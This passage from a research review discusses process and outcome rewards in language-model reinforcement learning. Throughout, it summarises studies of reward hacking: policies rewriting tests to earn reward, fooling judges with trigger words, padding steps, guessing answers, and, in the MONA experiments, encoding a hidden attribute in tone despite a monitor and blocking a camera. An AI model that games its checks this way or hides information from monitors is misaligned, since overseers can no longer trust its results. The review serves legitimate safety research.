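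PRIME's token rewards are differences between successive running totals, as in potential-based shaping, but PRIME does not set the final total to zero. So the scorer's prediction stays in the return as extra reward, including any error in it, until an update corrects the error. PRIME also subtracts the other responses' average token reward from each token's reward. If that average is negative, each extra token raises the return, much as line breaks changed the return under PURE's faulty baseline.

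Cui and colleagues write that PRIME fundamentally mitigates reward hacking. Their evidence is the scorer's accuracy and the policy's training rewards and benchmark results. Every PRIME run also included the outcome reward, so the experiments don't show what a policy would do with an updated scorer as its only reward. Updating the scorer also requires reference answers, which limits PRIME to problems where an outcome reward is already available.

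### Tying step rewards to the final answer

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, keep the scorer frozen and change what it predicts. In their method, Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), the scorer estimates $h(t)$, the probability that step $t$ puts the correct answer out of reach, given that no earlier step did. The probability that the solution is still on track after step $t$, and the reward for that step, are

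$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\big(1 - h(k)\big), \qquad r_t = \log\big(1 - h(t)\big).$$

Over a solution with $T$ steps, the rewards add up to $\log S(T)$, the log of the predicted chance that the final answer is correct. For example, three steps with risks of 10%, 20% and 5% have rewards of −0.105, −0.223 and −0.051, which add up to −0.380, the log of 0.684. No step's reward can be above zero, so adding filler steps can't raise the total. Adding 150 filler steps with a risk of 2% each would lower it by about 3.

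The scorer learns from each solution's final result and the position of its first error, taken from Math-Shepherd's step labels. When choosing among 128 answers to each MATH500 problem, it reached 56.6% accuracy if trained with these positions and 38.2% if trained without them. A majority vote reached 44.8%. But adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve PRIME's type of scorer.

CRM's $S(t)$ can only fall, so its scores aren't values in the usual sense. They can't represent a rising chance of success, as in the exercise about three even numbers, or a recovery from a mistake such as dividing by $x$.

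Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary step scores | 36.9% |
| CRM | 48.5% |
| Outcome only | 43.7% |
| CRM and outcome | 49.7% |

CRM did better than the outcome reward without using any reference answers during policy training. Almost half of its lead comes from four problems on the 2024 AIME, but it was ahead on all six benchmarks.

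Zhang and colleagues measured hacking directly by tracking the reward, accuracy, response length and share of repeated phrases. With ordinary step scores, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell and responses became more repetitive, but training with CRM stayed stable. This stability is the best evidence here that a frozen scorer can work as the only reward, although the policy was larger than Tiwari and colleagues' and trained on many more problems.

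Keeping each step's reward at or below zero doesn't fully explain the result. Taking the logarithm of ordinary step scores does this too, but responses became very short and accuracy stayed low. The same happened when the researchers kept CRM's scorer but used $1 - h(t)$ as the reward, without the logarithm. That version adds reward for every extra step, so accumulated reward doesn't easily explain the shorter responses.

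The theoretical argument for CRM is weaker than the experiment. Zhang and colleagues derive the reward from potential-based shaping, with $\log S(t)$ as the potential, and cite its guarantee that the best policy stays the same. But that guarantee requires the potential to be zero at the end, which it isn't here, and without an outcome reward the scorer's prediction is the entire return. The logarithm can also favour a less accurate policy even when the predictions are right on average. A policy with a 100% chance of success on half the problems and 1% on the rest has an accuracy of 50.5% and an average log-probability of −2.30. A policy with a 30% chance on every problem has a higher average log-probability, −1.20.

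### Letting the answer checker limit the step scores

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, use step scores only when the outcome reward gives no signal. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training is ordinary GRPO. If every answer is wrong, each step gets credit for its own score and all later ones,

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k},$$

where $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$ in response $i$, which has $S_i$ steps. Training then standardises these credits across the group. Groups with only correct answers don't use the step scores.

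The gate opens often, because a policy that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 66% of groups. After one pass through the MATH training problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy still failed every attempt on 40% of them. The scorer is also least reliable on these hard problems. Agrawal and colleagues found that Qwen's scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500, but many correct solutions to harder problems scored low.

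Even so, the gate made a large difference. The table shows the smaller policy's average accuracy on six benchmarks. With outcome rewards alone, that average was 24.8%.

| Credit from step scores | Used on every problem | Used only when all attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Product of all scores, for the whole response | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Sum of current and later scores, for each step | 21.7% | 27.8% |

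The choice of formula matters much less once the gate is in place. About two-thirds of VeriGate's 3-point gain over outcome rewards comes from one benchmark, AMC.

Agrawal and colleagues also prove that adding the same amount to every credit $c_{i,j}$ for a problem, or multiplying them all by the same positive factor, leaves the update unchanged. They present this as protection against a common kind of hacking. The proof doesn't cover a scorer that overrates every step by 0.1, because the error accumulates across steps. The first step's credit rises by 0.6 in a six-step response and by 6 in a sixty-step one, so training can still reward padding when all attempts fail.

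They did measure hacking, on 2,969 MATH problems that the policy had failed in every attempt after initial training. When the product of the scores was the reward, it rose rapidly while correctness stayed nearly flat. In a further check, they also graded responses with Math-Shepherd's scorer, which had played no part in training:

| Training method | Qwen's scorer, used in training | Math-Shepherd's scorer | Correct answers |
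|---|---|---|---|
| Product of scores | 0.508 | 0.033 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 1.6% |

The policy trained on the product had learned to get high scores from one scorer. VeriGate reduced this, but its policy gave no more correct answers. A policy can also learn something useful from a hacked reward. Policies trained only on the hard MATH problems averaged 23.4% on the six benchmarks with the product and 24.7% with VeriGate, but only 14.9% with outcome rewards.

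Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use step scores on every problem but adjust them according to the outcome. Their method, PROGRS, combines a frozen scorer's ratings into one score $S_i$ per response, with a deduction where neighbouring ratings fluctuate. It then adds a multiple of $\tilde S_i$ to the usual outcome advantage:

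$$\tilde S_i = \begin{cases} S_i & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ S_i - \text{mean}(S_{\text{wrong}}) & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

In one example, the policy had to find the maximum of an expression in four variables. It assumed that all four were equal and got 3/4, when the answer is about 0.81. This fluent but wrong solution scored 0.736. Subtracting the average score of the wrong solutions to that problem, 0.643, left it a bonus of only 0.093. If every attempt fails, this adjustment gives no extra protection, because GRPO would subtract the group's mean anyway. Training then still reinforces the highest-scoring wrong solutions.

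Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that subtracting the mean leaves the average update unchanged, as a baseline would. The baseline proof requires subtracting the same amount from every possible response, but PROGRS subtracts it only from wrong ones, and the policy influences which responses are wrong:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(\text{wrong})\,\nabla \log \pi\big] = \nabla \Pr(\text{wrong}) = -\nabla \Pr(\text{correct}).$$

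Subtracting a positive mean from wrong responses therefore pushes the policy towards correct answers, much as a larger outcome reward would. This may explain part of the method's success. With eight responses per problem, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 35.6% on six benchmarks with PROGRS, 32.2% without the subtraction and 30.7% with outcome rewards alone. A run with a larger outcome reward and no step scores would help separate this effect from that of the step scores.

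The researchers attribute the drop without the subtraction to reward hacking, but they infer this from accuracy and response length and don't compare the scorer's rewards with correctness during training. The evidence from length is mixed, since removing the subtraction increased the average response from 1,157 to 1,274 tokens on the 2025 AIME but reduced it from 1,043 to 1,016 on the MinervaMath benchmark.

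## Right answers by wrong reasoning: gaming the final outcome

PRIME, VeriGate and PROGRS all use final answers to limit the damage from a scorer's mistakes. Their protection is only as good as the final answer is as a sign of sound reasoning. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) divides the responses a checker accepts into correct ones and accepted errors, and points out that the training objective counts both. If "correct" also requires sound reasoning, the value of a partial solution is

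$$V(s) = \Pr(\text{accepted and sound}) + \Pr(\text{accepted and unsound}).$$

A better estimate of the value doesn't remove the second term, because it is part of the value.

Suppose that on a multiple-choice question with four options, the policy can either attempt a derivation, which gives the right answer 20% of the time, or rule out two implausible options and guess between the others, which works 50% of the time. If it does each equally often, the value of the problem is 0.35. Attempting the derivation has an advantage of −0.15 and guessing has +0.15, so training favours guessing. If the answer were instead an integer from 0 to 999 and the policy could not narrow it down, a guess would succeed once in a thousand attempts, and the derivation would have an advantage of about +0.10. Questions whose answers are small integers fall in between. When a question asks how many real solutions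 an equation has, always answering 2 might work 40% of the time.

A theorem by Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, seems to rule this out. Let α be the chance of a right answer after correct reasoning, β the chance after incorrect reasoning, $p$ the share of responses with correct reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large GRPO group, the average advantages are

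$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{ for correct reasoning,} \qquad \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{ for incorrect reasoning.}$$

Whenever α is greater than β, correct reasoning has a positive average advantage and incorrect reasoning has a negative one. In the multiple-choice example, suppose that among derivations, only sound ones reach the right answer. Then α is 1, β is 0.28, and the average advantages are +1.36 and −0.15. But the −0.15 is an average of failed derivations, at −0.73, and guesses, at +0.31, so guessing is still reinforced. The policy can attempt a derivation but can't ensure that it is sound, and attempts average −0.31. Correct reasoning therefore becomes more common only if the policy improves at derivations faster than it stops attempting them. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that α may not always exceed β, but in this example guessing is reinforced even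 though α is greater.

### How often a right answer hides unsound reasoning

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, looked for such cases in a 4-billion-parameter model that they had trained with PPO on final answers alone. Four annotators examined its solutions to problems from four mathematics benchmarks and sorted the flaws behind right answers into six types:

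| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected condition | Dividing by x without checking that it isn't 0, when the solution is x = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserting a true rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Jumping from confused working to the correct x = 1003 | 21 |
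| Unproved assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Harmless error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5, when only the absolute value counts | 15 |

Some of these flaws are more serious than others. A neglected condition may be a gap in an otherwise good solution, but a miracle step leaves out the solution altogether.

To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. The model may have memorised some answers before reinforcement learning began, but the researchers say the evidence is only a correlation.

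They also report that, given 1,024 attempts at each 2024 AIME problem, the model produced at least one sound solution to 26.7% of them. Counting every right answer, regardless of the reasoning, raises the figure by 31 points, to about 58%. This gap is weak evidence about ordinary training, because AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 uniform random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

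Larger models take shortcuts too. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied what they call solution hacking, where a model reaches the right answer by searching, guessing or recalling it instead of giving the derivation the problem was meant to test. A panel of language models flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition-level problems, and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Among right answers to the harder problems, the panel flagged 44.1% of those from GPT-4.1, an older model included for comparison, 21.0% of those from GPT-5.5, and 8.2% of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

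Some of these shortcuts are sound. In the paper's main mathematical example, a model had to find six consecutive primes from their 32-digit product. It took the sixth root, tested the numbers nearby and found six primes with the right product. A number has only one prime factorisation, so this check proves the answer. Ren and colleagues still count the method as a hack because it avoids the intended number theory.

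Their claim that all the reported rates are lower bounds is also too strong. On 300 expert-labelled solutions, the panel caught 61% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. If those error rates held everywhere, the panel would overstate any true rate below about 30%. The low rate on easy problems suggests that false alarms are rarer there, so the increase with difficulty is more convincing than any single percentage.

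### Does training teach the shortcut?

Ren and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning on final answers encourages guessing and checking, since a guess sometimes earns a reward and giving up never does. They present this as a conjecture, and their data don't clearly support it. The flagged share fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% over three versions of Gemini Pro, although it rose again in the latest Claude Opus they tested. Developers change much more than the amount of reinforcement learning between versions, so these trends can't confirm or rule out the conjecture.

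The conjecture lacks a controlled experiment, but *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* reports one for a different kind of shortcut. A model is given descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to find a rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". A simple checker applies the rule to the same trains and checks whether it gives the right directions. A model can pass this check without finding a real rule by listing each train's direction, as in "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west". A stricter checker renames the trains before applying the rule, so a list fails but a real rule still works.

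The researchers trained two copies of the same model, one with each checker. With the simple checker, a gap between the reward and the stricter checker's score opened midway through training and kept growing, while training with the stricter checker kept the gap near zero. Only the checker differed, so the simple checker's reward caused the shortcut. Existing models trained on checkable rewards, including GPT-5, also took the shortcut of listing trains, mostly on the harder tasks, but models without such training never did.

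A policy can also change the check itself. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown-Code, a set of puzzles in which the model must combine three or four integers to reach a target number. The model returns its solution and the test for that solution as two files, and is told to leave the test unchanged. The reward comes from running the returned solution against the returned test, so the model can earn it by rewriting the test. The researchers measured hacking as the difference between this reward and the score on the original test.

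When the policy trained only on the checkable reward, the hacking rate exceeded 96%. With accurate value estimates, the cheating step would have had the highest advantage. For example, if the policy has a 20% chance of success before it writes the test file, writing a test that accepts anything raises that chance to 100%, an advantage of +0.8. The useful second line in the even-numbers exercise had an advantage of only +0.1.

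A penalty for drifting from the starting policy didn't help. Damani and colleagues attribute this to the penalty comparing individual tokens, while cheating is a property of the whole response. A simpler explanation is that the penalty was too small. If the starting policy cheats in 10% of its responses, a policy that always cheats has drifted by about 2.3. At the strongest setting they tried, 0.01, the penalty for that drift is 0.023, far less than the reward gained by cheating.

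The experiment made the exploit easy to find because, before reinforcement learning, the model had been trained on demonstrations, a tenth of which contained hacking. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports that only two of eight models in the original Countdown-Code experiments learned to hack without such training. Damani and colleagues made the reward depend on more than the outcome by multiplying it by a second network's estimate of whether the files came from the demonstrations. This reduced the hacking rate to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%.

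### When the checker is wrong

Rule-based checkers for mathematics err mostly by rejecting right answers (false negatives) rather than accepting wrong ones (false positives). Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three common checkers against GPT-4o's verdicts, which agreed closely with human judgments. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but the checkers rejected 14% of right answers on average, and 22% on the hardest set. They failed more often on stronger models' answers, which came in more varied forms.

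Checkers that use a trained model vary more, as these measurements collected by Gupta and Joshi show:

| Checker for mathematics | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model, on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, on calibration sets | 2.0% | 39.2% |

High error rates don't necessarily ruin training. Suppose a checker accepts a share $a$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $b$ of right ones, whatever else the response contains. A true value $V$ then becomes

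$$\tilde V = a + (1 - a - b)\,V .$$

With the language model's error rates, values of 0.8 and 0.9 become 0.74 and 0.79. The better state still has the higher value, but the gap shrinks by half, so learning is slower. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the training rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Other models tolerated fewer reversed rewards, and one collapsed when 30% were reversed.

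Errors that the policy can trigger are much more dangerous, even if they are rare at first. In another experiment, the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", and accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. Real judges have similar weaknesses. One policy learned to start 94% of its responses with "Thought Process:" because that opening was enough to get the judge's approval. The PURE experiments had the same kind of collapse after the checker began accepting repetitive text.

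Huang and colleagues show that a more accurate checker can be easier to exploit. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with a rule-based checker, and in other runs had a small general-purpose language model review the answers that the rules rejected. The best average score over six benchmarks was 55.0% with rules alone and 57.3% with the reviewer added. Fine-tuning the reviewer to recognise right answers made it more accurate on a fixed test set, but the policy learned to fool it, and the best average was only 55.6%. Testing the reviewer on fixed answers had not revealed the patterns that the policy would find to fool it.

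### What stricter checks can remove

One response is to make the outcome harder to fake. Renaming the trains did this very well, but the designers knew which shortcut they had to block. In software, each new test blocks only the wrong programs that fail it. According to Gupta and Joshi, a program searching for loopholes in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed every test on 28.5% of sampled tasks. Adding tests can also cause the opposite error. When language models wrote extra tests to close such gaps, 61.9% of those tests wrongly rejected the correct patch.

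Answers that are hard to guess also make the final outcome harder to game. Ren and colleagues found a hack rate of 16% on PHYBench, where the answers are formulas, and 42% on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, even though PHYBench is also very difficult. They treat the link between answer format and hack rate as only suggestive, since the two benchmarks differ in many other ways. But a larger range of possible answers doesn't stop a model from remembering the right one. Mang and colleagues' model recalled answers about as often on OlympiadBench, where the answers include expressions and functions, as on the AIME. New problems would address recall better than longer answers would.

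Formal proof does the most to prevent right answers by wrong reasoning, because a proof checker such as Lean verifies every inference. A lucky guess or an unjustified step can't pass without a proof, so the outcome reward covers the reasoning as well. But Lean checks the proof only against the formal statement, which may not match the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks with 4,833 findings, including trivial statements and loopholes in the surrounding software. Another system translated ordinary answers into formal statements before proving them, and only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right.

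### Does the reasoning improve along with the answers?

Outcome rewards reinforce both good reasoning and shortcuts, so experiments have to determine which effect is larger. Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on final answers alone. They counted a problem as solved only if at least one of $K$ attempts had both a right answer and correct reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each solution several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand.

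The trained model did better on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every $K$ up to 1,024. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because the problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. When only the answers counted, the base model caught up at large $K$, which lucky guesses could partly explain. The trained model's advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on a set with many physics problems. The judge might also be biased toward the trained model's longer, more careful style, so a larger set of human verdicts would make the finding more secure.

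Wen and colleagues then repeated the training and tracked how the reasoning changed. The share of right answers with correct reasoning rose from the first steps onwards. After 180 steps, though, nearly all answers to the easier training questions were right, while a substantial share of the reasoning was still flawed. The outcome reward can do little to correct those flaws, because the policy learns nothing from a group with only right answers.

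In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found less improvement when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle. To test whether the model used its reasoning, they cut the reasoning short at different points and measured how much the probability of the model's answer changed. To test whether the reasoning was clear enough to stand alone, they removed the answer from it and checked whether GPT-4o mini reached the same conclusion with and without the original question.

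Outcome training raised accuracy, but the model relied less on its reasoning on 19 of the 40 tasks, and its reasoning became less clear on 17. Reliance and clarity both improved reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well, so the written reasoning contributed little.

Neither test measures whether the reasoning is correct, so these results don't contradict those of Wen and colleagues. The results also fit the definition of value as the model's chance of success. If a model can already produce the answer from the question, that chance is the same before and after each line of reasoning. Every line then has an advantage of zero, and on average training neither improves nor discourages it. On AIME problems, the model usually needs the working to reach the answer, so better working raises the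 value.

Using values learned from final outcomes as a baseline removes the reward for extra lines, keywords and other features that hand-designed step rewards score, but a policy still gets full reward for guessing correctly or rewriting a test. More accurate values may even help it learn such a shortcut faster, because they reduce noise in the updates and can identify the exact step that led to the reward.

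## The case for judging steps directly

A model that rewrites a test file gets no reward until the test runs, but reinforcement learning then credits that reward to the earlier step that made it possible. Advocates of process supervision think this is how models learn exploits that take several steps, so they propose judging each step on its merits, without waiting to see what it leads to.

Stuhlmüller and Byun make the argument in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay for the research organisation Ought. An outcome measure can't fully distinguish a good result from one that only looks good. As systems become more capable, they put more of their effort into raising the measure, and they will eventually corrupt a sensor or an institution if that is the easiest way to raise it. People who understand what each part of a system does, and why, have grounds to trust the result before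 they see it. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the deployment plan. Judging steps also suits tasks whose outcomes arrive too late to train on, such as forecasting the long-term effects of a vaccine.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, apply the argument to an assistant that talks to the same users repeatedly. If training rewards total satisfaction, the assistant can increase its reward by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action separately, and later ratings don't count towards earlier actions, nudging them brings no extra reward. The assistant might still influence people, but training no longer reinforces this. Penalising manipulation, by contrast, works only when someone can detect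 it.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument about written reasoning in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They say process supervision directly rewards a line of thought that people endorse, while outcome supervision uses the result as a proxy for good behaviour.

### Early experiments in mathematics

Uesato and colleagues ran the first broad comparison, using a 70-billion-parameter model and school-level word problems from GSM8K. Human annotators looked for faulty steps in solutions that reached the right answer.

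| Training | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then a scorer trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then a scorer trained on step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two methods gave similar answer accuracy but different rates of faulty reasoning. In one solution with the right answer, the model wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day". The size of the difference is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% could be anywhere from 7.9% to 31.7%, and the 11.4% anywhere from 4.8% to 18.0%, depending on whether an error counts when only one annotator reports it. Process supervision in this comparison meant imitating complete human solutions, so the result is only weak evidence about step rewards.

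The last two rows compare scorers, which the researchers used both in training and to choose among 96 answers. Training a scorer on step labels brought no clear benefit over training it on final answers. The final-answer scorer used the simplest kind of outcome-derived value target, which copies the final result to every step. Yet its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with the final results only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the network found it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer, and they warn that this may not hold elsewhere. In later tests on the olympiad problems in ProcessBench, scorers trained on rollouts were much worse at finding errors than one trained on human labels.

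Lightman and colleagues collected far more step labels, about 800,000 across 75,000 solutions, and used them to train a scorer based on GPT-4. The solutions it picked from many samples were correct on 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, its picks were correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a scorer trained on final answers and 61.3% for majority voting. The step-trained and answer-trained scorers had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also trained smaller scorers on identical solutions with different labels, and those trained on step labels still did better. They attribute the difference from the earlier result to scale, since the two methods perform similarly when there are few step labels.

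Lightman and colleagues conclude that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better. But they used the scorers only to select finished solutions and never trained a policy on them, so no policy could learn to exploit the scorers' mistakes. In the later PURE experiments, a policy came to answer problems with "Thank you" after being trained on a scorer that had learned from human step judgements.

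### MONA: approval without later rewards

Step rewards alone don't stop the backward flow of credit, because ordinary reinforcement learning still adds all later rewards to a step's return. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, cut this link. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision* treats it as a new name for an older idea that Holden Karnofsky credits mainly to Paul Christiano. Where ordinary training looks for the action $a_t$ with the highest expected return, MONA maximises only

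$$r^I(s_t,a_t) + r^A(s_t,a_t).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer may look far ahead but has to predict the consequences before seeing them. A plan can therefore earn credit only if it makes sense to the overseer in advance.

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. A judge rewarded tests for being valid and correct, regardless of how well they covered the problem, and this reward had a tenth of the weight of the reward for passing. Suppose a varied set of tests and a trivial set are both fully valid, and the model's code passes 60% of the varied tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training credits the varied set with 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 and the trivial set with 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. MONA credits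 each set with only the judge's 0.1, so it does not favor trivial tests. An accurate value estimate would still favor them, because the model has a better chance of reward after writing them.

In the experiment, ordinary training reached a higher measured reward than MONA, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests. Both methods used exactly the same reward function.

In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to pass on nationality through tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. Changing only the stated nationality greatly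 reduced this model's score but had no effect on the model trained with MONA. A monitor penalised mentions of nationality, but the penalty probably didn't cause the concealment, because the model behaved much the same when the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign.

The third environment was a small grid in which an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects this. Agents trained with a long horizon blocked the camera with one box so they could score twice. Fully myopic agents did not block it, although they needed accurate approval to complete the task reliably.

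### Why rollouts can't supply the approval

Farquhar and colleagues also tried calculating approval in the loan task from outcomes. They let a frozen copy of the model finish each episode and used the result to reward the rewriting step. The reward hacking returned because the policy learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy's decision.

This is strong evidence that outcome-derived values can be unsafe even when they contain no designer's preference. The frozen model's rollouts measured the chance of reward correctly, but the reward favoured using nationality. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues exclude step scores that depend on observed outcomes, including those in *Math-Shepherd* and *AlphaMath Almost Zero*.

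MONA also provably finds the best policy if approval equals the value of the next state under the best policy. "Best" here means highest-scoring under the reward as written, so if that policy is a hack, this approval would teach the hack. Still, the result shows that short-sighted training need not produce short-sighted behaviour. If approval instead equals the next state's value under a weaker expert's policy, MONA's policy earns at least as much reward as the expert's.

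MONA can't learn a good strategy if the overseer fails to see its merit. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They expect MONA to earn less measured reward than ordinary training almost by definition, and they advised against using it for the systems of early 2025 because developers could still detect and fix reward hacking in those systems.

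This drawback could be severe for a reasoning model. In the exercise about three even numbers, the reward for answering 18 would reach only the last line, and the reward for calling the middle number n would depend entirely on a judge's opinion. In a solution with hundreds of steps, the judge would have to approve of an unusual idea long before it produced a result. The experiments don't show how severe the drawback would be, because their language-model tasks had only two steps each.

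MONA also does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Smaller steps are easier to judge, but the overseer must then foresee more of the plan.

### What the warning about hand-designed rewards covers

People use "step reward" for a surface rule that measures a feature of the text, a judgement of whether the step is valid, and approval of the step as part of a plan. These can give very different verdicts on the same line:

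| Line in a solution | Surface rule (a point per line) | Validity | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3n = 48, so n = 16" | Reward | Reward | Reward |
| A restatement of the problem | Reward | Reward | None |
| Dividing x² = 5x by x and losing x = 0 | Reward | None | None |
| "Now find a formula", with no formula | Reward | Reward, since it contains no error | Depends on whether the judge expects one to follow |

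The warning about hand-designed rewards applies fully to rules that reward surface features, because a policy can produce the feature without the reasoning it's supposed to accompany. It applies less to rewards for validity, because although a preference for true statements is also a preference about how to reason, it is usually part of what the designer wants. Rewarding validity is still risky if the rewards are summed, since a policy can accumulate true but useless lines, or if the judge makes mistakes.

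Approval is meant to reflect the overseer's preferences, and Farquhar and colleagues even allow a hand-coded function to supply the approval. This is a bias, but it is an objection only where the outcome measure is more trustworthy than the overseer. That is often true for a mathematics problem with a reliable answer key, but not for a loan decision that should ignore nationality, where the outcome measure itself was flawed.

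A hand-written rule can measure more than surface features. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes checking steps with "contracts", which are programmatic tests derived from each operation's declared input and output types. By contrast, according to the paper, process reward models bring back at the step level the gameability that checkable outcomes removed. Fluent wording can't help a step pass a contract, but the contract may test very little. If a step has to return an integer, both the correct n = 16 and the miscalculated n = 14 pass.

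Some training targets combine several of these meanings. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) adds the discounted final result to a label for the step's validity, so that one scorer predicts both. If each part is worth a point and the discount is small, a wrong step that led to a right answer and a right step that led to a wrong answer both get about 1, so the sum can't be used to tell them apart.

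### Credit up to the first error

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, use a step scorer only to find the first error in a wrong solution. Their method, VPPO, places the error at the first step that Qwen's 7-billion-parameter scorer rates below 0.8. Tokens in a correct solution get a credit of 1. In a wrong solution, tokens before the error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. Training then subtracts the group's average from these credits.

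Partial credit for the early part of a failed response gives a training signal even when every attempt fails. If the first 34% of tokens in each response get a credit of 0.5 and the rest get zero, the average credit is 0.17, so the early tokens have an advantage of +0.33 and the later ones −0.17. A wrong solution can never receive as much credit as a correct one, however many steps it has.

The policy still learned to exploit the step reward. Each step began at a marker such as "Step 4", and a large step containing an error earned nothing. By splitting that step into many small ones, the policy could place most of its text in steps before the error and earn credit for it. Liu and colleagues reduced this by withholding credit from the tokens just before the error, over a span as long as the question. They acknowledge that the method still depends on the step markers.

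With that change, VPPO's average over eight mathematics benchmarks was 1.4 to 1.9 points higher than GRPO's for three models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. Mixing the average step score into the reward gave worse results than GRPO for all three. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) suggests that averages are a poor signal because they give partial credit for valid steps inside a flawed argument. In its rankings, the weakest model's average step score was 77% of the strongest model's, though a stricter measure separated them by about 52%. Penalties for format and for the first error brought the step scores closer to human judgements.

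Liu and colleagues also argue that failed solutions contain useful beginnings. On 8 of 30 AIME problems, the policy failed all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the sound part of a failed solution. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the policy continued each failure 32 times and so had up to 1,024 more attempts at each problem.

### Requiring a correct answer as well

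Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, combine a judgement of the reasoning with a gate on correctness. They trained models on 105 problems, each with three linked parts, and supplied solutions to the first two parts as hints during training. OpenAI's o3-mini marked each response as correct or not and gave its reasoning a score $p$ from 1 to 5. The reward is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.6 + 0.4\,\min(1,\,p/4) & \text{if correct} \\ 0 & \text{if wrong.} \end{cases}$$

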